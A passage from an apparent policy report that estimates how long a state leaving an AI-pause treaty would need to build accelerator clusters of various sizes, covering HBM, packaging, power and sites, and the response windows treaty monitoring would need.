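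The wafers also take time to become accelerators. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of an HBM wafer to a finished chip. If China started its memory and logic wafers on the same day, it would have its first finished logic wafers after three months and its first accelerators after five. At 5,000 memory wafers a month, it would start the last memory wafers after five and a half months and finish the last accelerators after ten and a half. A building converted as fast as xAI's Colossus 2, with work starting on the same day as the wafers, would be ready after eight. HBM would therefore finish last unless CXMT could start more than about 9,000 wafers a month. (TrendForce's longer manufacturing time for HBM would add about three months, and HBM would then finish last even at 30,000 wafers a month.)

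An embargo wouldn't have much effect on this, because the United States already bans the most important import, HBM. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling will supply enough HBM for 80,000 accelerators in 2026, but calls the estimate highly speculative. A wider embargo would mainly hurt CXMT's expansion. American controls already cover the tools that fill the vias, but China can still import most bonders and grinders. Chinese companies including Naura are developing their own stacking tools.

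### Accelerators without HBM, and clusters to put them in

China may have a way to avoid the memory problem. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses memory similar to the LPDDR in phones, because its bandwidth is low and the modules in a purported photograph sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Tom's Hardware describes the memory as HBM and notes that Huawei hasn't said who makes it.

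If Epoch AI is right, CXMT could make the memory for 100,000 of these accelerators in less than a day, because its three factories can each process about 100,000 DRAM wafers a month. The 950PR has about half the arithmetic speed and half the memory bandwidth of an H100, so by the earlier formula two of them could replace one H100 in both ordinary training and generation-heavy work. But Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, not for training, and a large training run on it would be better evidence than its published speeds. The possibility of using the 950PR is the main reason for only medium confidence that HBM comes last in China. If the chip works for training, the building or the final debugging would probably take longest.

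Huawei has plenty of experience with large systems. Its CloudMatrix connects 384 accelerators across 16 racks. Epoch AI lists the next version, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for the fourth quarter of 2026. Each SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 accelerators, so 13 would be enough for the example cluster. But accelerators in distant racks share links that can become congested, so software has to keep most traffic between nearby accelerators.

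That software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained its own Pangu Ultra model on 8,192 Ascends. A Chinese cluster could therefore work, but operators other than Huawei might need months to get a stable run.

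Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* reports that Huawei moved up its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. That chip will also need memory and working software, so the faster schedule doesn't solve either problem.

Electricity is the easiest step for China. Goujon and colleagues report that China has been adding about 100 GW of coal capacity a year, and that most of its coal plants run less than half the time. Huawei's 910C systems use about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 racks for the same computing power, so a cluster equal to 100,000 Blackwells would need about 750 MW, which is roughly the coal capacity China adds in three days. Crews would still need months to connect the site to power and install cooling.

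### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan has the strongest logic and packaging industries of the four, and it is expanding both. TrendForce reported that the second phase of AP7, a TSMC packaging complex in Chiayi, would start production in 2026. The first phase, where archaeologists had found remains, would follow in 2027. According to NDTV, AMD is investing more than $10 billion in Taiwan's chip industry, including partnerships with three packaging firms.

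Fuel is Taiwan's main weakness. The island imports nearly all of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates a large share of its electricity. An embargo that included fuel would soon shut down factories as well as data centers. If the embargo covered only chip supplies, HBM would probably be the last component to arrive, but confidence in this is low because Micron has large memory factories in Taiwan and the government could order them to keep working. If imports continued, Taiwan could make the accelerators within months and would probably have to wait for a building with enough power to run them.

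South Korea is the only one of the four whose own companies make both advanced logic and plenty of HBM. SK hynix had 50% of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung had 33%. Samsung can also package accelerators itself, and Amkor has plants in the country. But their packaging lines are probably small, since TSMC does close to 90% of the world's advanced packaging. If South Korea could package only 2,000 wafers a month, the example cluster would take at least five months from the first finished wafers, and a converted building would be ready at about the same time. Packaging would then be finished last if foreign toolmakers stopped selling to South Korea. If imports continued, the country could buy tools or packaging abroad, and the building would probably be finished last. Confidence is low in both cases because neither Samsung nor Amkor publishes its capacity for packaging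 accelerators.

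## How the slowest step changes with cluster size

A withdrawing state might want 10,000 accelerators or a million, rather than the example cluster's 100,000. The first accelerator takes about ten weeks at any of these sizes, and the wait for a missing tool doesn't change with cluster size either. But a packaging line takes ten times as long to fill an order ten times as large. The slowest step therefore depends on both the size of the cluster and what the state already has.

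### What each cluster needs

Nvidia's Blackwell B200 accelerator, for example, has two nearly full-reticle logic dies and eight HBM3E stacks in a CoWoS-L package, according to TechInsights' teardown, *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). Making 100,000 B200s would require 200,000 good logic dies and 800,000 HBM3E stacks, before any losses.

Packaging losses raise those numbers. Epoch AI puts the packaging yield for the B200 between 65% and 95%. At the 86% yield used earlier, the state needs 233,000 good dies and 930,000 stacks.

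Each logic die covers about 800 mm², so around 60 fit on a wafer. Epoch AI estimates a die yield of 40 to 70%, with 60% most likely. A 60% yield gives 36 good dies per wafer, so the cluster needs about 6,500 wafers once packaging losses are included. The earlier figure of 5,000 was based on a 70% yield and left out packaging losses.

The number of packages per packaging wafer is less certain. Epoch AI estimates it by laying out the logic dies and memory stacks, allowing 11 by 11 mm for each stack, and counting how many of the resulting interposers fit on a wafer. For a B200 this gives a rectangle of roughly 54 by 53 mm, and 16 of those fit. If the margins add 2 mm in each direction, only about 13 fit. An assumption of 15 is therefore reasonable but slightly optimistic. (The ten per wafer used earlier came from a forecast for 2027, when many packages will be larger.)

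Epoch AI estimates that a site with Blackwell racks needs 2.44 times the power of the chips alone, so a 1.2 kW chip needs 2.9 kW at the site. At that rate, 100,000 Blackwells need about 290 MW, close to the earlier estimate of 300 MW. The older method in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, based on Hopper servers, gives about 1.5 kW for a 700 W H100, a lower multiplier of about 2.1.

| Needed for | 10,000 accelerators | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Basis |
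|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 650 | 6,500 | 65,000 | Epoch AI's die yield |
| HBM stacks | 93,000 | 930,000 | 9.3 million | Assumed 14% packaging loss |
| DRAM wafers for the stacks | 2,900 | 29,000 | 290,000 | Assumed 55% HBM yield |
| Packaging wafers | 780 | 7,800 | 78,000 | Assumed 15 packages each |
| Site power | 29 MW | 290 MW | 2.9 GW | Epoch AI's multiplier |
| Commercial cost | $0.8 billion | $8 billion | $78 billion | Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt |

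Packaging the middle cluster takes a little over three days at 70,000 packaging wafers a month, TSMC's approximate capacity at the end of 2025, but nearly eight months at 1,000 a month. TrendForce expected TSMC and its partners to approach 200,000 a month in 2026, and at that rate even the largest cluster would take about 12 days.

A million Blackwells do as much arithmetic as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI expected the most powerful data center of 2026, Colossus 2, to reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, so the largest cluster here would be somewhat more powerful than anything running that year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system of June 2030 will have 2 million chips and need 9 GW, possibly spread over several sites.

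### Three levels of preparation

All three cases below assume that the state can switch 20,000 logic wafers a month to accelerators, which is under 6% of Epoch AI's estimate of world output at 3 to 5 nm in late 2025. The other capacities are also assumptions.

The unprepared state has an ordinary DRAM factory and a finished HBM design, but no line for HBM or advanced packaging. It orders the tools on the day it finishes its first logic wafers. By the earlier estimates, its packaging line starts in month 11 and its first HBM stacks are ready in month 17. At full output, the new lines handle 10,000 packaging wafers and 20,000 DRAM wafers a month.

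The partly stocked state has memory, substrates and network parts for 100,000 accelerators, plus a packaging line of 2,000 wafers a month. For a bigger cluster, it has to order the same tools as the unprepared state. The fully prepared state has parts for whatever size it chooses, a packaging line of 10,000 wafers a month, and powered sites.

The first two states start work on their sites when they start their first logic wafers, three months before the clock starts. For the smallest cluster, refitting an existing building at Colossus 1's pace takes four months, so the site is ready in month 1. A site for 100,000 accelerators takes eight months at Colossus 2's pace, so it is ready in month 5. The largest cluster needs about as much power as Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene had together when each reached 1 GW. The slowest of those took 29 months, so a state that built three such sites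 at once would have them ready in month 26.

If output rises in a straight line to its full rate over two months, an order that would take *n* months at full output takes *n* + 1 months, or 2√*n* months if *n* is less than one. The partly stocked state can package 2,000 × 15 × 0.86, or 25,800, good accelerators a month at full output. The last accelerator in an order of 100,000 is therefore ready in month 7, after 2.3 months to produce the first accelerator, 3.9 months of full output and one month added by the ramp. If it takes another month to install the last racks and get a training job running stably, the cluster works in month 8.

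The table gives the month each branch would finish if nothing else delayed it. For the logic, packaging and memory columns, this is the month the last accelerator would be finished.

| State and cluster size | Logic | Packaging | Memory | Site | Cluster works | Finishes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared, 10,000 | 3 | 13 | 20 | 1 | 21 | Memory |
| Unprepared, 100,000 | 3 | 15 | 21 | 5 | 22 | Memory |
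| Unprepared, 1,000,000 | 7 | 22 | 34 | 26 | 35 | Memory |
| Partly stocked, 10,000 | 3 | 4 | In stock | 1 | 5 | Packaging |
| Partly stocked, 100,000 | 3 | 7 | In stock | 5 | 8 | Packaging |
| Partly stocked, 1,000,000 | 7 | 19 | 33 | 26 | 34 | Memory |
| Fully prepared, 10,000 | 3 | 3 | In stock | Ready | 4 | Packaging |
| Fully prepared, 100,000 | 3 | 4 | In stock | Ready | 5 | Packaging |
| Fully prepared, 1,000,000 | 7 | 11 | In stock | Ready | 12 | Packaging |

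An unprepared state saves less than two months by building a cluster of 10,000 accelerators instead of 100,000, because it waits 17 months for its first memory stacks either way.

A stock of memory for 100,000 accelerators saves 14 months on a cluster of that size but only about one month on a cluster of a million. A state building the larger cluster could still run its first 100,000 accelerators from month 8 and add more when new memory arrived. The next packages would be finished around month 19, so the cluster would have only 100,000 accelerators for nearly a year.

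In the fully prepared cases, packaging finishes last, but the reason depends on the size of the cluster. At 10,000 accelerators, the ten weeks of testing and packaging take up nearly all the time, and a larger line would save at most about two weeks. At a million, the line can't keep up with the logic factory. If it could handle 24,000 wafers a month, it would keep up, and the cluster would work in month 8 instead of month 12. The state would also need 9.3 million stacks in storage, which is a lot but less than the roughly 13 million China obtained before 2026.

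As production grew, the main constraint on the commercial market also shifted from packaging toward memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers used 99% of CoWoS supply in the first quarter of 2025 but only 84% in the fourth. Their share of HBM rose to 97% over the same year. Part of the change came from newer accelerators that carry more memory, and part from export controls that cut China's purchases. Epoch AI warns that its quarterly figures are less reliable than its annual ones, so the trend only modestly supports the schedule.

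### Which inputs change the answer

The partly stocked state with 100,000 accelerators is the most sensitive case because its packaging line and site finish only two months apart. Each row below changes one input and holds the rest constant.

| Change | Cluster works in month | Finishes last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Packaging |
| 40% of logic dies work, not 60% | 8 | Packaging |
| First accelerator takes 14 weeks, not 10 | 9 | Packaging |
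| 10 packages per wafer, not 15 | 10 | Packaging |
| Six-month ramp, not two | 10 | Packaging |
| Packaging line of 1,000 wafers a month, not 2,000 | 12 | Packaging |
| Packaging line of 10,000 wafers a month | 6 | Site |
| New buildings at Abilene's pace | 17 | Site |
| 1,000 logic wafers a month, not 20,000 | 11 | Logic |
| 65% of packages work, not 86% | 21 | Memory |

Packaging yield has the largest effect because it determines how many accelerators the state can build from its stored memory stacks. If 65% of packages work, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the stacks are enough for only about 76,000 accelerators, and the state can't build the rest until its HBM line starts. In practice it would probably run the 76,000, which could be working about as early as the full cluster in the first row. Stockpiling for an exact number of accelerators is a serious risk, which another 300,000 stacks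 would remove.

Logic yield hardly matters because the factory is so much bigger than the packaging line. Logic would finish last only if the state switched fewer than about 1,700 wafers a month. Once the packaging line passes about 4,600 wafers a month, the site becomes the slowest branch.

The unprepared cases are harder to change. Having part-finished DRAM wafers ready would save three months, but memory would still finish last. If another country sold the state enough HBM, packaging would finish last instead, and a cluster of 100,000 would start working in month 16. Ordering all the tools and starting the site a year earlier would move the date from month 22 to month 10, with memory still finishing last.

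For a million accelerators, the size of the HBM line matters more than its starting date. Tripling it to 60,000 DRAM wafers a month would move the unprepared state's date from month 35 to month 29. Packaging would then limit output, and the site would finish only about two months before the last accelerators. Choosing the newer B300, which has 288 GB of HBM instead of 192 GB, would delay the date to month 43.

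### Epoch AI's estimate of a year per tenfold increase

Epoch AI has similarly estimated how long a company needs to go from planning an AI project to deploying the model, depending on how much it invests in computing. At each higher level of investment, the company faces a slower kind of constraint.

| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
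| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Together these figures imply about one extra year for every tenfold increase in computing. Epoch AI says the effect could be smaller and that four months is plausible, but the same passage gives a central estimate of eight months rather than a year.

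The servers and network for the three clusters would cost about $0.5 billion, $5 billion and $54 billion, according to Epoch AI's cost model. The smallest would fall under buying GPUs, the middle one between the two kinds of data center, and the largest between upgrading a factory and building one.

In the schedule above, a tenfold increase in cluster size adds an average of 7 months for the unprepared state, 15 for the partly stocked one and 4 for the fully prepared one. Epoch AI's estimate of a year is within that range. But going from 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators adds at most 4 months for any of the three states, while going from 100,000 to a million adds between 7 and 26. The largest increase comes when the state runs out of stock and has to open a new line.

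Epoch AI's estimate is based on how companies invest. Investors don't know what a much larger model would earn, so they prefer to increase spending tenfold, see the returns, and then decide whether to increase it tenfold again. They can't judge the returns until the model is in use, so longer projects slow the growth of spending. A government that had decided to leave a treaty could pay for the full cluster at once. Epoch AI suggests that a program with enough political will behind it, such as a Manhattan Project for AI, could shorten the times.

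The two estimates also differ because Epoch AI's includes the time a chip factory needs to get equipment, install it and reach good yields. The wait for equipment, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, is 12 to 18 months on its own. A withdrawing state already has its factories, so the slowest items in Epoch AI's table don't apply to it.

Other differences make the state slower. A company can buy memory and packaging from the world's best suppliers, and Epoch AI's table has no separate entry for either. An unprepared state has to build both lines itself, so it needs 21 months to get 10,000 accelerators, which a company could buy in about six months. The table also covers a company's whole stock of computing rather than one cluster, so we can't use it to confirm the date in any row of the schedule.

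### How long other states have to respond

If a state withdraws openly, the others can use the entire interval between its first finished wafers and a working cluster to respond. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, that would be five months if the state were fully prepared and 22 months if it were unprepared. The others would also have the three months of wafer fabrication beforehand, if they knew about it, and the months of the training run afterwards.

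Secret preparation matters more for small clusters. According to *Is a pause enforceable*, a summary of Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of treaty proposals, *How to Catch a GPU*, enforcement probably fails below around 10,000 H100-equivalents because clusters that small could escape detection even if the builder isn't actively hiding them. Even the smallest cluster here is over twice that size, so other states would have a fair chance of finding it, though active concealment could raise the threshold.

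A September 2026 proposal would provide much more time by limiting AI during a pause so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to go from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. The proposal defines dangerous AI as a system that can either improve itself without human help or help carry out attacks with biological weapons.

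The two to three years include a large margin for error. AI progress speeds up as models become better at AI research, so its pace is harder to predict than that of uranium enrichment. The proposal targets three years because a misjudgment could then still leave one year, whereas a one-year target could leave only four months. The authority could also adjust the limit. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, it could order the destruction of the strongest permitted models or lower the number of chips anyone may hold.

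That target concerns AI capability, so the time needed to build a cluster can provide only part of it. In the schedule, only the two clusters of a million accelerators built without full preparation take more than two years, and a fully prepared state has any of its possible clusters working within a year. An agreement that left phone-chip factories running and ignored stockpiles would have to get most of its two to three years from other measures, such as restricting which models a state could start from.

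*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) asks how much response time an agreement needs for both sides to prefer keeping it. In its economic model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause. If the follower secretly resumes, it catches up through its own research and knowledge that leaks from the leader. The leaks slow as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

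Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive without imposing burdens that outweigh the agreement's benefits. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from a successful secret advance. If inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of *m* a month and the other side has *w* months to respond, they catch a cheater in time with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheater who is caught ends up in the race, so cheating is on average no better than cooperating once *mw* reaches ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

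Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation and loses 27 times *m* to monitoring, where *m* is the number of discoveries a month, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by that rate gives a critical response window of 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, each country loses more to the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it gains from the agreement.

The follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. It falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, dropping below the critical window in month 18.9. If computing power doubled every three months, it would drop below the window in month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the critical window to about 3.4 months and keep the agreement worthwhile through month 31.8. If the follower had as much computing power as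 the leader, its catch-up time would be 4.4 months at the start of the pause, so the agreement would never hold at the original monitoring cost.

These numbers are illustrative because the payoffs depend on the values placed on survival and strategic control, and Gan writes that no evidence guides those values. The standard of deterrence is also low. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time, and cheating is deterred only because the race that follows discovery is so damaging.

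The 6.9 months isn't directly comparable with the dates in the schedule, because Gan's follower already has its computers, while a withdrawing state has to build a cluster first. If the state had no other large cluster, its rivals would have the building time as well as the catch-up time. With a five-month build and a catch-up time of 5.7 months, they would have nearly 11 months, although the model doesn't cover that case.

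Gan's mechanism may still apply to chip production. In the model, the visible gap in AI capability stays the same while growing computing power shortens the time to respond. Under a treaty that counts only AI chips, a state could buy memory, expand its packaging lines and build ordinary data centers without changing the count. By the schedule's figures, this would cut its time to a cluster of 100,000 AI chips from 22 months to five.
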